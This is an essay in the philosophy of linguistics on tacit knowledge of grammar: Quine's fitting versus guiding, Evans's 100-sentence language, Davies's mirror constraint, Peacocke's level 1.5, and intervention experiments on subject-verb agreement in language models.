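# Does a network that shares a grammar's causal structure draw on grammatical information? Causal abstraction and Peacocke's level 1.5

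## Background: fitting a rule and being guided by it

In English, a verb agrees in number with its subject (*the key is*, *the keys are*). "The key next to the cabinets" therefore takes *is*, even though a plural noun comes right before the verb. Large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, handle such sentences well. Suppose that one of them always gives the right form, and that researchers find a state inside it that behaves like "subject number". When they switch only that state from singular to plural, *is* changes to *are*. Does the model then use the information that verbs agree with their subjects, or does the rule merely give a correct description of how the model works inside?

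Language models are artificial neural networks, which consist of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit has a number, its activation, and each connection between units has another number, its weight. To find a unit's activation, the computer multiplies the activations in the layer below by the weights on their connections to the unit, adds up the products, and usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum (one that turns negative sums into zero, for example). Training adjusts the weights until the network predicts well. After that the weights are fixed, while the activations change with every input. Language models also have a mechanism called attention, which lets the activations at one word depend on those at earlier words. A single unit rarely represents just one thing. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*,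 mention a unit in an image classifier that responded both to lipstick and to wild boars. Researchers therefore often look for a direction, which is a weighted combination of many activations, instead of a single unit.

The supposition about subject number is close to fact. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman 2026) examined six language models and found, late in each network, a single direction that governs the choice between singular and plural verbs. The test score was the chance that a model favours a plural verb more strongly after a prompt with a plural subject than after one with a singular subject, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is complete inversion. The unaltered models scored between 0.81 and 0.93, so "always right" is an idealisation. When Schiffman flipped the direction, no model scored above 0.10. After "The key next to the cabinets", the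 flip lowered the probability of *is* from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of *are* from 0.06 to 0.75. Schiffman had located the direction using only four verb forms (*is*, *are*, *was*, *were*), yet flipping it while a model wrote freely also produced "artificial intelligence have", whose verb is not one of the four.

### Grammars

A grammar here is a finite set of rules or axioms from which facts about the sentences of a language follow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* compares it to the rules of chess and the axioms of geometry.

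Some grammars deal with form. In the generative grammars that the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced, an operation joins two expressions into a larger one. In a toy example from Mallory's *Generative Linguistics and the Computational Level* (2024), *the* and *dog* make *the dog*, *likes* and *the dog* make *likes the dog*, and *the cat* and *likes the dog* make a sentence. Because the operation can apply to its own results, a few rules cover endlessly many sentences. Other grammars deal with meaning. Their axioms state what the words mean, and their theorems state the conditions under which each sentence is true.

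The steps of such a derivation are logical steps and need not match any sequence of events in a speaker. Mallory points out that a generative derivation starts from the most deeply embedded phrase, while a listener has to start from the first word. A correct grammar therefore doesn't determine what happens inside the people or machines whose sentences it covers.

### Fitting and guiding

The philosopher W. V. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, distinguished two relations a rule can have to behaviour. A rule *fits* behaviour when it truly describes that behaviour. For example, equations of motion fit the way a cyclist rounds a corner, even if she has never seen them. A rule *guides* behaviour only when the rule is one of the behaviour's causes, which for Quine requires that the person know the rule and be able to state it.

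His example is a pair of Danish schools. One teaches English from an old-fashioned grammar on the Latin model, and the other uses the streamlined system of the linguist Otto Jespersen. He supposes that the two systems are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they generate exactly the same sentences. The boys from both schools end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit all the boys, but each guides only half of them. Both also fit native speakers of English, but neither guides them.

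Chomsky held that there is a middle case, in which native speakers have a particular system of rules in mind but cannot state it. On his view, a rival grammar can generate all the right sentences and still be wrong about those speakers. Quine granted that speakers must have some recursive habit for building sentences, since nobody learns infinitely many one at a time. But he doubted the idea that they unconsciously prefer one of two equivalent systems. Suppose one grammar divides a string *ABC* into *AB* and *C*, and another divides it into *A* and *BC*. Asking native speakers which division is right doesn't help, because that is the question the linguist has no test for. Quine thought a test might be found in speakers' dispositions to accept certain transformations or inferences and not others, but he wanted the criterion stated before he accepted that speakers have such a preference.

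Experiments on networks supply evidence that Quine did not have. Agreement can be described by two equivalent rules. One gives singular subjects singular verbs and plural subjects plural verbs, and the other gives plural subjects plural verbs and everything else singular verbs. No list of correct sentences could decide between them. Solinsky and Pakhomov studied Pythia-70M, a very small language model. When they removed the internal features that mark plural subject nouns as plural, the model produced singular verbs. Removing the corresponding "singular" features had less effect, so they infer that the network marks the plural and treats the singular as the absence of a mark. This favours the second rule as a description of the network's internal workings, but it is much less clear that the network has "heeded inarticulately" that rule, to use Quine's phrase for Chomsky's idea.

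### Chomsky's "cognize"

Chomsky at first said that speakers know the grammar of their language. Critics replied that this is unlike ordinary knowledge, which people can usually state or at least understand when it is stated. Most speakers can do neither with the rules of a technical grammar. The philosopher Martin Davies, as reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that such knowledge uses concepts the speaker has only tacitly and is cut off from inference to the speaker's other beliefs. Chomsky later offered the verb *cognize* to avoid the dispute over the word "know". In his view, speakers cognize both the particular facts about sentences that they consciously know and the rules from which those facts follow, and the two cases differ only in whether they are accessible to consciousness.

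How much this implies about what is inside a speaker is disputed. On one common reading, speakers have an explicit internal representation of the rules and consult it when they talk and listen. Collins (2022), in *Chomsky, Cognizing, and Tacit Knowledge*, takes Chomsky to use "knowledge of language" only to pick out the phenomenon that linguistics has to explain, without assuming anything about the kind of state that explains it. If Collins is right, one can accept that speakers of English know English grammar without having a view on whether any mechanism in them draws on it.

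A person can have information without drawing on it. A cyclist may be able to explain perfectly how her bicycle works and use none of that knowledge in a race.

### A language of 100 sentences

The problem is easier to see in a language much smaller than English. In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed one with ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, *F* to *O*. A sentence consists of one predicate followed by one name, so there are 100 sentences. The name *a* stands for John and *b* for Harry; *F* means bald and *G* means happy.

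Two theories state what these sentences mean. The listiform theory has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. Two of them are:

- "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald.
- "Gb" is true if and only if Harry is happy.

The articulated theory has 20 axioms, one for each word, such as:

- "a" denotes John.
- An object satisfies "F" if and only if it is bald.

It also needs a general rule of combination: a sentence made of a predicate and a name is true if and only if the object that the name denotes satisfies the predicate. Deriving the truth condition of "Fa", which the listiform theory lists, now takes three steps.

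1. By the rule of combination, "Fa" is true if and only if the object that "a" denotes satisfies "F".
2. By the axiom for "a", that object is John. So "Fa" is true if and only if John satisfies "F".
3. By the axiom for "F", John satisfies "F" if and only if John is bald. So "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald.

The same steps work with any of the ten names in place of *a* and any of the ten predicates in place of *F*. This gives 100 results, each of them word for word one of the listiform axioms, so the two theories have the same consequences for every sentence of the language.

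The two theories differ in whether their derivations share axioms. The articulated theory uses its axiom for *F* in ten derivations, those of "Fa" to "Fj", and its axiom for *a* in ten, of which only the derivation of "Fa" also uses the axiom for *F*. Removing the axiom for *F* therefore removes ten truth conditions, while removing an axiom from the listiform theory removes only one.

A sentence-by-sentence list for English would never end, but this one is short enough to memorize, so a speaker who understands all 100 sentences might have learned them either way. This is Quine's problem on a scale small enough to examine. Evans thought that a difference in speakers' dispositions could make the choice between the theories a factual matter.

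### Marr's three levels

Much of the later discussion uses the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of explanation for a device that processes information. The first level covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The second covers how the device represents its inputs and outputs, and the algorithm that leads from one to the other. The third covers the hardware.

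Marr illustrated his three levels with a cash register. At the first level, it does addition because of how shops work: buying nothing should cost nothing, and the order of the goods should not change the bill. At the second level, McClamrock (1991) recounts in *Marr's Three Levels*, the machine might use Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds 9. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm. At the third level, the digits might be positions of a notched metal wheel or electrical states of a circuit. Such descriptions allow some idealisation. McClamrock observes that an adder that fails only on enormous numbers is still well described as an adder, but one that fails on everything above 7 probably is not. For the same reason, it is reasonable to treat the language models' imperfect agreement as agreement.

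The scheme has no obvious place for the difference between Evans's two theories. They coincide at the first level, since both pair the same 100 sentences with the same 100 truth conditions. The second level is too fine, because two machines could both rely on the 20 word axioms and still run different algorithms, one looking up the name first and the other the predicate. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke's "level 1.5" lies between the two levels. It states the information a mechanism draws on and leaves open how the mechanism uses it.

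Marr put Chomsky's grammar at the first level, and Chomsky agreed. Mallory argues that both were mistaken, because a first-level theory characterises something the device does with its inputs and a generative grammar describes no processing. If Mallory is right, a linguist cannot infer a claim about a mechanism from a good grammar just by citing Marr.

### Four grades

A system fits a rule, in Quine's sense, when its outputs match the rule, whatever happens inside the system. This behavioural conformity is the weakest relation a system can have to a rule. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, shows that the same outputs can conform to different rules. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly may conform both to a rule about pointed and floppy ears and to a rule about slit and round pupils. Testing it on a picture of a floppy-eared dog with slit pupils would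 rule out one of them, but the other would still describe only the network's outputs.

Causal conformity also requires the system's internal causes, not just its outputs, to be organised as the rule or theory specifies. Two speakers of Evans's language could give the same 100 answers even if one has a separate internal state for each sentence and the other has a state for each word, which helps produce all ten answers involving that word. Only the second conforms causally to the articulated theory. Schiffman's flipped direction is evidence of causal conformity to a rule of agreement. Interchange interventions test for it more systematically by replacing part of a network's activity on one input with its activity on another. Causal conformity alone does not establish whether a system draws on information or has knowledge.

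Explicit representation is at the far end, where the system consults a rule that is written out or consciously stated. The Danish schoolboys meet this standard, as does a question-answering program that retrieves the stored sentence "Paris is the capital of France". Budding argues that neural networks do not meet it, because they have no store of rules apart from the weights that do the processing.

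Tacitly knowing a rule requires more than conforming to it but less than stating it in writing or consciously, and people disagree about what more is needed. Budding adopts Davies's account, on which a system tacitly knows a rule if the rule describes structures inside it that can be given a meaning and that play the right causal part in its behaviour. This comes close to causal conformity, though Budding acknowledges a long-standing objection to calling such a state knowledge, since a speaker can be in it without having the concepts needed to state the rule. On such an account, Schiffman's experiment is substantial but incomplete evidence that the models tacitly know a rule of agreement. Peacocke requires something different, that the mechanism draw on the information the grammar states. A network could perhaps respond to every flip exactly as these six models did without meeting that requirement.

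## The causal requirement: one internal cause for each axiom

Evans gave his criterion for choosing between the two theories of his 100-sentence language in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981). He proposed that knowing a theory of meaning tacitly means having a set of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own axiom. A disposition is a tendency to react in a certain way under certain conditions, as sugar tends to dissolve when it gets wet. Evans denied that speakers believe the axioms in the ordinary sense.

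Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, sets out what these dispositions are. A speaker tacitly knows that "a" denotes John if and only if she has a disposition of this kind:

- For any predicate Φ and any property P, if she tacitly knows that an object satisfies Φ if and only if it has P, and she hears the sentence "Φa", then she will judge that the sentence is true if and only if John has P.

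The disposition for a predicate has the same form. If she tacitly knows what a name denotes and hears "F" followed by that name, she will judge that the sentence is true if and only if the named object is bald.

Someone who had memorized the 100 sentences one by one would make the same judgements, so these definitions give no obvious reason to prefer the articulated theory. Evans replied that he meant "disposition" in a "full-blooded" sense. Ascribing a disposition in this sense means claiming that an underlying state causes the reactions, as the structure of sugar causes it to dissolve. The listiform theory then ascribes 100 states to a speaker, one for each sentence, while the articulated theory ascribes twenty, one for each word. Each of the twenty states helps to cause her reactions to ten sentences, and each reaction depends on two of the states.

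Wright complains that the definitions are circular, since the one for names mentions tacit knowledge of predicates and the one for predicates mentions tacit knowledge of names. He grants that this matches the ordinary idea of understanding a word, which is roughly the ability to understand sentences containing it if one understands the other words. But he thinks the description of a disposition should specify what the thing does and when. Evans can use the causal claim to avoid the circularity, because it identifies all twenty states together, by the sentences that each helps to explain, without using the phrase "tacitly knows".

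### Ten sentences or one

Suppose that someone could alter the state underlying an articulated speaker's understanding of "a", so that it contributes Harry instead of John. She would then take "Fa" to be true if and only if Harry is bald, "Ga" to be true if and only if Harry is happy, and so on through "Oa". Her understanding of these ten sentences would change, but her understanding of the other ninety would not, because they do not contain "a".

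A listiform speaker has no such state to alter. If someone alters her state for "Fa", she will reinterpret that sentence but still take "Ga" to be about John. She would need ten separate alterations to show the effect that one alteration has in the articulated speaker. Altering the states for both "a" and "F" in the articulated speaker changes the interpretation of nineteen sentences (ten for each word, less one because both lists contain "Fa"), while two alterations in the listiform speaker change the interpretation of two.

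Davies generalized the idea into a requirement in papers of 1987, 1989 and 1990. When several derivations in a theory share an axiom, the speaker must have a causal common factor, a single internal state or component that helps produce all the corresponding reactions. This is known as the mirror constraint, because the speaker's causal structure must mirror the structure of the derivations. It also applies to theories of real languages, in which one axiom may take part in infinitely many derivations. A speaker who meets the constraint shows causal conformity to the theory.

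### Learning, loss and revision

Nobody could alter a single state in a speaker's brain in this way, so Evans looked for less direct evidence. He thought a satisfactory account of the brain would be decisive, but that patterns of learning and loss could provide strong evidence before such an account existed.

How a speaker learns the language affects how many new sentences she can understand. The ten sentences "Fa", "Gb", "Hc" and so on up to "Oj" contain every word of the language once. A learner who works out from them what each word contributes could go on to understand the other ninety sentences without having heard them, whereas one who stores whole sentences would understand only the ten.

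When a speaker loses sentences, the evidence is which ones are lost together. If illness or forgetting destroys an articulated speaker's grasp of "Fa", Evans would expect the speaker to lose other sentences containing "a" or "F" at the same time. Coincidence is a poor explanation of this pattern. There are about 17.3 trillion ways to choose ten sentences out of 100, and only twenty of those choices are the complete set for one word. If damage removed ten sentences at random from a listiform speaker, the chance of removing one of these sets would be about 1 in 866 billion.

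Wright thinks that Evans was wrong to treat facts about the brain as decisive, because we would use evidence about learning and loss to decide which account of the brain to accept. This is a reasonable point about people, but it has less force for artificial networks, where researchers can alter an internal state directly and count the sentences that change.

The damage need not be random, however. The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) recounts a case, devised by Davies, in which the pattern of loss is misleading. A speaker has an internal record of the listiform theory, with each of the 100 axioms in its own cell of a ten-by-ten memory. Each cell needs two nutrients to keep its contents. One nutrient flows along the rows, one row for each predicate, and the other flows along the columns, one column for each name. If the supply to the column for "a" fails, the speaker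 forgets exactly the ten sentences that contain "a". Each sentence depends on two of the twenty supply lines, and each line supports ten sentences, so the lines satisfy Evans's arithmetic even though the speaker has stored only a list.

Davies argued that this causal structure is not sensitive to the information in the cells, since the nutrient would flow in the same way if they held recipes. He therefore added evidence from revision. When an articulated speaker learns that "a" now denotes Harry, the correction should spread to all ten sentences, whereas a speaker with the memory matrix can correct the cell for "Fa" without changing the cell for "Ga". Similarly, a direct intervention that cuts off a supply line can erase ten sentences, but no setting of the line will make them be about Harry. Replacing the value of a state is therefore a stricter test than removing the state.

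The requirement may not be strict enough. The blog post suggests that there might be an equivalent of the nutrient story for revision. Whenever the speaker corrects one cell in a column of the matrix, a device could copy the correction to the other nine. This device is harder to dismiss than a nutrient, because it has to change the part of each cell that concerns John without changing the part about baldness or happiness. But it might do this by matching the shapes of symbols, regardless of what they mean.

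### Twenty axioms or twenty-one

The articulated theory has twenty-one axioms, counting the rule of combination, but Evans required only twenty states. The rule has no disposition of its own because his definitions already guarantee that a speaker with the right dispositions for names and predicates will combine the two correctly. Wright takes this as a sign that the dispositions do not capture what the axioms state, since the theory would not work without the rule.

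Davies compared the articulated theory with a version that builds the rule into the axioms for predicates. Its axiom for "F" states that a sentence made of "F" and a name is true if and only if the object the name denotes is bald. This version has 20 axioms instead of 21, hence the subtitle of his 1987 paper, "can a 5% difference matter?" Each derivation uses two axioms, whereas a derivation in the articulated theory uses three. Evans described two states behind every reaction, so his description fits the 20-axiom version better than the theory he meant it to describe.

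On Davies's view, revision can also separate these two. Suppose the community begins to use its sentences as denials, so that "Fa" comes to mean that John is not bald. A speaker with a separate state for the rule of combination could reinterpret all 100 sentences by adjusting that one state. A speaker organised like the 20-axiom version would have to adjust ten states, each covering ten sentences. So the mirror constraint can distinguish theories that are much more alike than a list and a set of word meanings.

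### Davies's three conditions

In his 1990 paper, Davies asked what it would take for an artificial network to know a rule tacitly. Budding explains Davies's three conditions with an imaginary network that completes prompts about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

*Semantic description* requires that the system's inputs and outputs represent something. The network meets this condition because its prompts are about the Eiffel Tower or the Brandenburg Gate, and its answers name cities. Without the condition, a system whose inputs and outputs represent nothing, such as plumbing with shared pipes, could qualify.

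*Causal systematicity* is the mirror constraint adapted to networks. It requires that when several transitions from input to output share a pattern, there is "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" for them. A system is systematic only relative to a pattern. For example, a network might have one component for all prompts about the Eiffel Tower and another for all prompts about the Sacré-Cœur, or a single component for everything in Paris. We can distinguish such structures by intervening on the network. If it has a separate component for the Eiffel Tower, changing that component should change the answers to all prompts about the tower but not about the Sacré-Cœur. If the network has memorized each prompt separately, changing one prompt-answer pair affects only that pair.

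*Syntactic structure* concerns what brings the common factor into play. All the inputs that the component has to handle must share some property that determines how the system processes them. "Syntactic" here refers to the physical properties of an input that give it its effects, not to grammar. An example is the shape of the written letter "a", which all ten sentences about John contain.

None of these conditions requires a stored statement of the rule. If a mechanism responds to every sentence containing "a" by contributing John to the resulting judgement, its working can amount to tacit knowledge that "a" denotes John. The inputs and outputs must have a meaning, but the common factor between them need not.

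### The coffee problem

Davies nevertheless concluded that networks with distributed representations do not have tacit knowledge of rules. In such a network, a word corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and the pattern varies with context. Budding's example is the word "coffee", which is likely to produce somewhat different activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". A symbol on a page, by contrast, looks the same wherever it occurs. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky used the term "dimension shift" for the move from whole concepts to these finer, shifting features.

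If the occurrences of "coffee" don't all share a pattern, the network fails the condition of syntactic structure. It may then process the word differently in different contexts, so there may be no causal common factor either. An axiom for "coffee" would describe such a network only approximately, because it would group similar but separate cases under one rule. Budding replies by weakening the condition so that similar patterns are enough.

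The argument also has a gap, because different patterns can share a property. Suppose three units have the activations 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 for "coffee" in one phrase, and 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 in the other. No unit has the same activation twice, yet the first two add up to 1.1 both times. A later unit that adds those two and ignores the third would receive the same input from both phrases. Whether real networks contain such constant sums is an empirical question. The direction that Schiffman found for subject number is a property of this kind, although it lies late in the networks and not at the input. Davies's argument shows that we cannot assume a distributed network has a common factor, but it doesn't rule one out.

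### Networks and look-up tables

Schröder (1998), in *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought*, points out that if Davies was right about distributed networks, his criterion has the odd result of putting them in the same class as look-up tables. A look-up table for Evans's language implements the listiform theory with 100 separate entries. It fails the criterion because it has no common factors, while a distributed network fails because its common factors are at best approximate. But a table has no answer for a sentence it doesn't list, whereas a network often handles new sentences well, and changing one of its weights can affect many answers.

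Schröder proposes a modified reading of causal systematicity and connects it with the idea that one categorical base can have several dispositions. A categorical base is the underlying condition that gives a thing its dispositions. In a metal, for instance, the same mobile electrons are largely responsible for its tendencies to conduct electricity and heat. Similarly, a single set of weights might underlie a network's dispositions for "a" and "F", without a separate part for each.

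This repair is sensible as far as it goes, since it is hard to see why tacit knowledge should depend on whether a system keeps its dispositions in separate places. But it makes the causal requirement less testable. If all twenty dispositions have the same base, altering the base may change all 100 sentences, and the contrast between changing ten sentences and changing one disappears. The repair may also stop the requirement from excluding the look-up table, because the table as a whole is also one physical thing and responds to all ten sentences containing "a" just as an articulated speaker would.

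To exclude the table, one must require that some single change to the base would alter the ten sentences containing "a" and leave the other ninety alone. A network could meet this requirement if changing its activity along one direction had that effect, even if the change involved thousands of units. The table would need ten rewritten entries, and whether these may also count as one change depends on how freely one may group a system's parts.

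Schröder also challenges Evans more directly. He argues that whether a single rule is causally effective is a separate question from whether it is psychologically real, so an implicit rule might be real without having effects of its own. Wright had reached a similar position by a different argument. He suggested treating a theory of meaning like a program that would explain how pigeons find their way home. Researchers would first work out what information a device needs to home as pigeons do, and then ask how the birds embody it. Wright saw no reason in advance why each axiom of the program should correspond to exactly one brain state.

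### Why a theory of meaning?

Suppose a speaker has twenty states in exactly the pattern that Evans described. Wright asks why anyone should express this fact with axioms about what words mean. One could keep the list of 100 truth conditions to cover the meanings and add a purely causal remark, for example that one state of the brain helps to explain the speaker's competence with every sentence containing "a". The evidence from learning and loss would then not require an axiom stating that "a" denotes John. On this view, the mirror constraint may show only that the speaker is sensitive to the form of the word.

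According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, the philosopher Alexander Miller replied that a theory counts as a theory of meaning if the constraints on it ensure that it yields the right meanings, whatever its axioms are about. That may settle what to call the theory, but it leaves open whether the state behind "a" carries the information that "a" denotes John or is merely a shared cause of ten reactions.

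Davies made the stronger claim that descriptions of tacit knowledge state information the speaker draws on, since he placed them at Peacocke's level 1.5. This fits his treatment of the memory matrix, where he rejected the nutrient lines because they were insensitive to what the cells contained. But his three conditions do not list this sensitivity as a separate requirement. They might still exclude the nutrient lines, because a nutrient only keeps the memory working and does not take the speaker from sentence to judgement. They give no similar ground for excluding a component that does take her from sentence to judgement but responds only to the shape of the letter "a".

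## Peacocke's level 1.5: the information a mechanism draws on

One component in a speaker could help produce all ten of her reactions to sentences containing "a" without having anything to do with John. It would have to meet some further condition to carry the information that "a" denotes John. Explanations at level 1.5, which Peacocke (1986) introduced in *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, bear on that condition because they specify the information a mechanism draws on. For example, a level 1.5 explanation of the articulated speaker of Evans's language could say that she understands "Fa", "Ga" and the other eight sentences containing "a" by drawing on the information that "a" denotes John.

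"Information" here has roughly its everyday sense. It is something one can put in a that-clause, as in "the information that 'a' denotes John". It is not the engineering measure of how unpredictable a signal is.

### Between the function and the algorithm

At Marr's first level, the speaker who memorized whole sentences and the speaker who works from the words compute the same function, from 100 sentences to 100 truth conditions. But the explanation of why each speaker takes "Ga" to be about John is different. The memorizer has the information that the whole sentence is true if and only if John is happy. The other speaker has information about "a" and information about "G", and she uses the same information about "a" when she hears "Fa".

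The problem also arises for larger languages. Balcarras (2023), in *Functionalism and tacit knowledge of grammar*, gives the example of minimalist grammars, the kind Chomsky developed in the 1990s. For every minimalist grammar there is a grammar of another type, called multiply context-free, that generates the same strings of words and assigns them the same tree structures. Its rules are different and can take up exponentially more space. So a linguist could know the structure that a speaker gives to every sentence and still not know which rules are hers. Balcarras points out that the multiply context-free grammar could turn out to be right despite its size, if researchers found neural mechanisms corresponding to its rules. In 1986 Chomsky had imagined a similar discovery, that certain mechanisms in the brain correspond to one set of principles and not to an equivalent set. Level 1.5 offers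 one interpretation of "correspond", which is that the mechanisms draw on what those principles state.

Marr's second level, by contrast, requires details irrelevant to this question. A speaker who hears "Fa" might look up the name first or the predicate first, or she might work by elimination. She would start with all 100 truth conditions, strike out the ninety that are not about John, and then the nine of the remaining ten that are not about baldness.

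An experiment would distinguish the algorithms. If someone interrupted the speaker halfway, a name-first speaker would know whom the sentence was about but not the property ascribed to him, and a predicate-first speaker would know the reverse. Yet all three algorithms draw on the information that "a" denotes John and that "F" applies to bald things. A level 1.5 description therefore covers a family of algorithms. Searching a list of 100 sentences for a match is outside this family, although it computes the same function.

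Anyone who knew the algorithm, and what each of its steps was about, could work out the information it draws on, so one might object that this is not a separate level. The level is still useful, because a psychologist can have evidence about the information long before she has evidence about the order of the steps. Evans's evidence from learning and loss is of this kind. If a speaker loses the information that "a" denotes John, she should lose the same ten sentences whichever of the three algorithms she follows.

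### A case from perception

Peacocke intended level 1.5 for perception as well as language. A suitable illustration is the kingfisher, which the philosopher Michael Devitt discusses and Pereplyotchik (2017), in *Psychosyntax*, takes up. The bird dives at fish it has seen from above the water. Light bends when it leaves the water, so the fish is not where it appears to be, and the bird has to correct for this. Measured from the vertical, let φ be the angle of the light in the air and θ its angle under water. The two are related by

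sin φ / sin θ = μ,

where μ is about 1.33 for water. Light that reaches the bird at 40° was travelling at about 29° before it left the water.

A first-level description pairs every φ with the right θ. Two birds could fit that description and still have different mechanisms. Suppose one bird's mechanism has a single adjustable quantity that plays the part of μ, while the other's has a separate correction for each angle. To fish in a liquid that bends light more strongly, the first bird would need one adjustment, and the second would need a new correction for every angle. Only the first bird is a plausible candidate for drawing on the information that light bends in this ratio.

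This does not mean that the bird does trigonometry. Devitt considers it absurd that a kingfisher represents the value of μ and the equation and then calculates θ. Pereplyotchik is willing to say that some subsystem inside the bird represents the two angles, but he sees no reason to think that it represents the equation.

### The Informational Criterion

In "When Is a Grammar Psychologically Real?" (1989), Peacocke used this idea to say when the rules of a grammar describe a speaker's psychology as well as her language. His Informational Criterion can be set out in five steps.

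1. Take some rules of the grammar, R1 to Rn.
2. Let p1 to pn be what these rules state.
3. Take a statement q that one can derive from p1 to pn.
4. Consider the subject's state concerning q, that is, the state in which she has the information that q.
5. The rules are psychologically real for her if the explanation of that state is that a mechanism or algorithm in her draws on the information that p1 to pn.

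In Evans's language, R1 could be the axiom for "a", R2 the axiom for "F" and R3 the rule of combination. R1 then states p1, that "a" denotes John, and R2 and R3 state p2 and p3. From these one can derive q, that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald. Both the articulated speaker and the memorizer have the information that q. The articulated speaker has it because she draws on p1, p2 and p3, which makes the three axioms psychologically real for her. The memorizer has it because she stored q itself.

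Suppose the memorizer now reads in a linguist's notes that "a" denotes John. She then has the information that p1, which helps to entail q, but she still consults her list when she hears "Fa". The axiom for "a" is not psychologically real for her, because the information it states does not explain her understanding.

A speaker can also satisfy the criterion for some sentences and not for others. For example, someone might learn "Fa" to "Fj" by heart, as people learn idioms, and later work out what each name and the other nine predicates contribute. Ninety of her states would then come from information about words and ten from storage. Asking whether the articulated theory as a whole is real for her would be misleading, but the criterion can be applied to each q separately.

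The subject's state concerning q need not be a belief, and she need not have been in it before she heard the sentence. This matters for languages larger than Evans's. A grammar of English has infinitely many consequences, and as Balcarras notes, a finite head cannot hold a separate inner sentence for each. For any one of these consequences, Peacocke asks what puts the speaker into the corresponding state when she needs it.

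The criterion also does not require her to react to "a" on its own. Balcarras doubts that people typically interpret arbitrary pieces of sentences. If someone said "snake next to you", he would understand it as short for the complete sentence "There is a snake next to you". Information about a word can explain how a speaker understands sentences containing the word, even if she never does anything with it in isolation.

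### Rules that license a transition

Some rules permit a step rather than state something, as in "from φ, move to ψ", where φ and ψ now stand for contents, not angles. Such a rule states no p for the mechanism to draw on, so Peacocke added a clause for these cases. In the passage that Balcarras quotes, a mechanism or algorithm in the subject must use the type of transition that the rule expresses. This means that the subject is in a state that can cause her, when she is also in a suitable state with the content φ, to move into a state with the content ψ.

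The rule of combination can be recast this way. Let φ be p1 and p2 together, and let ψ be q, the truth condition of "Fa". A speaker uses the rule if something in her has the power to take her from φ to ψ, and to make the corresponding transition for any other name and predicate.

We have good reason to treat at least some rules like this. Suppose that every rule had to be a statement the speaker draws on. She would still need a way to get from p1, p2 and p3 to q. If that were a further statement, p4, she would need a way to get from all four statements to q, and so on without end. So at some point she has to take the step without drawing on a further statement about how to take it.

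The clause also helps explain how the rule of combination can be psychologically real, although Evans's account gave it no disposition of its own. The rule can be a power to move between states, rather than a twenty-first item of the same kind as the twenty word axioms. Davies's comparison of the 21-axiom theory with the 20-axiom version then depends on whether a speaker has one power that takes this step for all 100 sentences or ten powers that each work for only one predicate.

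However, one state's power to cause another is not enough. Pereplyotchik considers the possibility that the kingfisher works by reflex, with activity in its visual system directly producing the muscle signals for the right dive. The visual activity would then have the power to cause those signals, but we would not need to say that either state represents an angle. The transition clause would not apply, because it concerns movement from one informational content to another. To tell whether the clause applies, we therefore need to know what gives a state such a content.

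### The connections a state must have

Peacocke answers that a state has a content of this kind only if it is suitably connected with the rest of the subject's abilities. His example, as Balcarras quotes it, is a state whose content specifies the meaning of "man". That state must be connected with the subject's possession of the concept *man*, with whatever underlies her ability to recognize the word "man", and with her general grasp of predication (roughly, her understanding of what it is to say something about something). Such states are also used in both perceiving and producing sentences, and they let the subject take part in conversation "now as perceiver, now as producer".

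The state behind "a" must therefore be linked to the speaker's ability to think about John and to her ability to recognize "a" when she hears or reads it. It should also help her arrive at the thought that John is bald when she hears "Fa", and produce "Fa" when she wants to say that John is bald.

The condition excludes a clerk who sorts cards printed with the sentences of Evans's language but doesn't know that it is a language. Her cabinet has 100 trays, with a row for each predicate and a column for each name. She has learned one habit for each letter, so twenty internal states explain her 100 correct responses. If someone altered her state for "a", she would put ten cards in the wrong column. An observer could label every tray with a truth condition, and her sorting would then agree perfectly with the articulated theory. But her state for "a" has no link to any thought about John, so on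 Peacocke's condition it does not have the content that "a" denotes John.

Ordinary beliefs can fail to qualify for a different reason. The memorizer who read the linguist's notes does have thoughts about John and believes that "a" denotes him. But her belief plays no part in how she hears or produces sentences, so it is not the sort of state Peacocke has in mind. Balcarras says the same about the belief that "man" means *man*.

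Peacocke applied the condition strictly, holding that if a state can exist without the required connections, it cannot be identical with a state that has the content. Suppose that the articulated speaker's state for "a" depends on the firing of a particular group of cells. In principle, the same cells could fire in the same way in a laboratory dish, with no links to hearing, speech or thoughts about John. So the informational state is not identical with the firing, even in the speaker. At most, the firing amounts to that state because of its connections. An experimenter who recorded only those cells and their immediate effects would therefore not have enough evidence to say what information they carried.

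The condition specifies which abilities the state must be connected to, but not what the connections must be like. Peacocke called their nature "a fascinating and difficult question" and left it open. Some ordinary cases show why it is difficult. A child may understand a name before she can pronounce it. An adult who becomes deaf can no longer recognize the name by ear, and some people with brain injuries understand speech much better than they produce it. It would be odd to say that all of them lack the information that the name denotes John. But if a state can survive the loss of a connection, then on Peacocke's strict principle that connection was never required, and one could keep removing abilities from the list by imagining one loss after another.

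The most promising solution is to read the requirement as being about function. A heart valve has the function of preventing blood from flowing backwards even when it is too damaged to do so, and a state might likewise have the function of serving speech in someone who has lost the ability to speak. Peacocke used the word "function" for the role these states play, so this reading has some support. A defender of it would still have to explain where a state gets its function, which is hard even for people and harder for machines. Balcarras takes "suitable states" to be states identified by their causal role, and he raises a dilemma for Peacocke on this point.

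### One account or two?

Balcarras reports that Peacocke and Davies each wrote that their two accounts of tacit knowledge are equivalent. This equivalence would make it hard to separate causal conformity from drawing on information, because any speaker who has a causal common factor for all the derivations that use an axiom would also draw on the information the axiom states.

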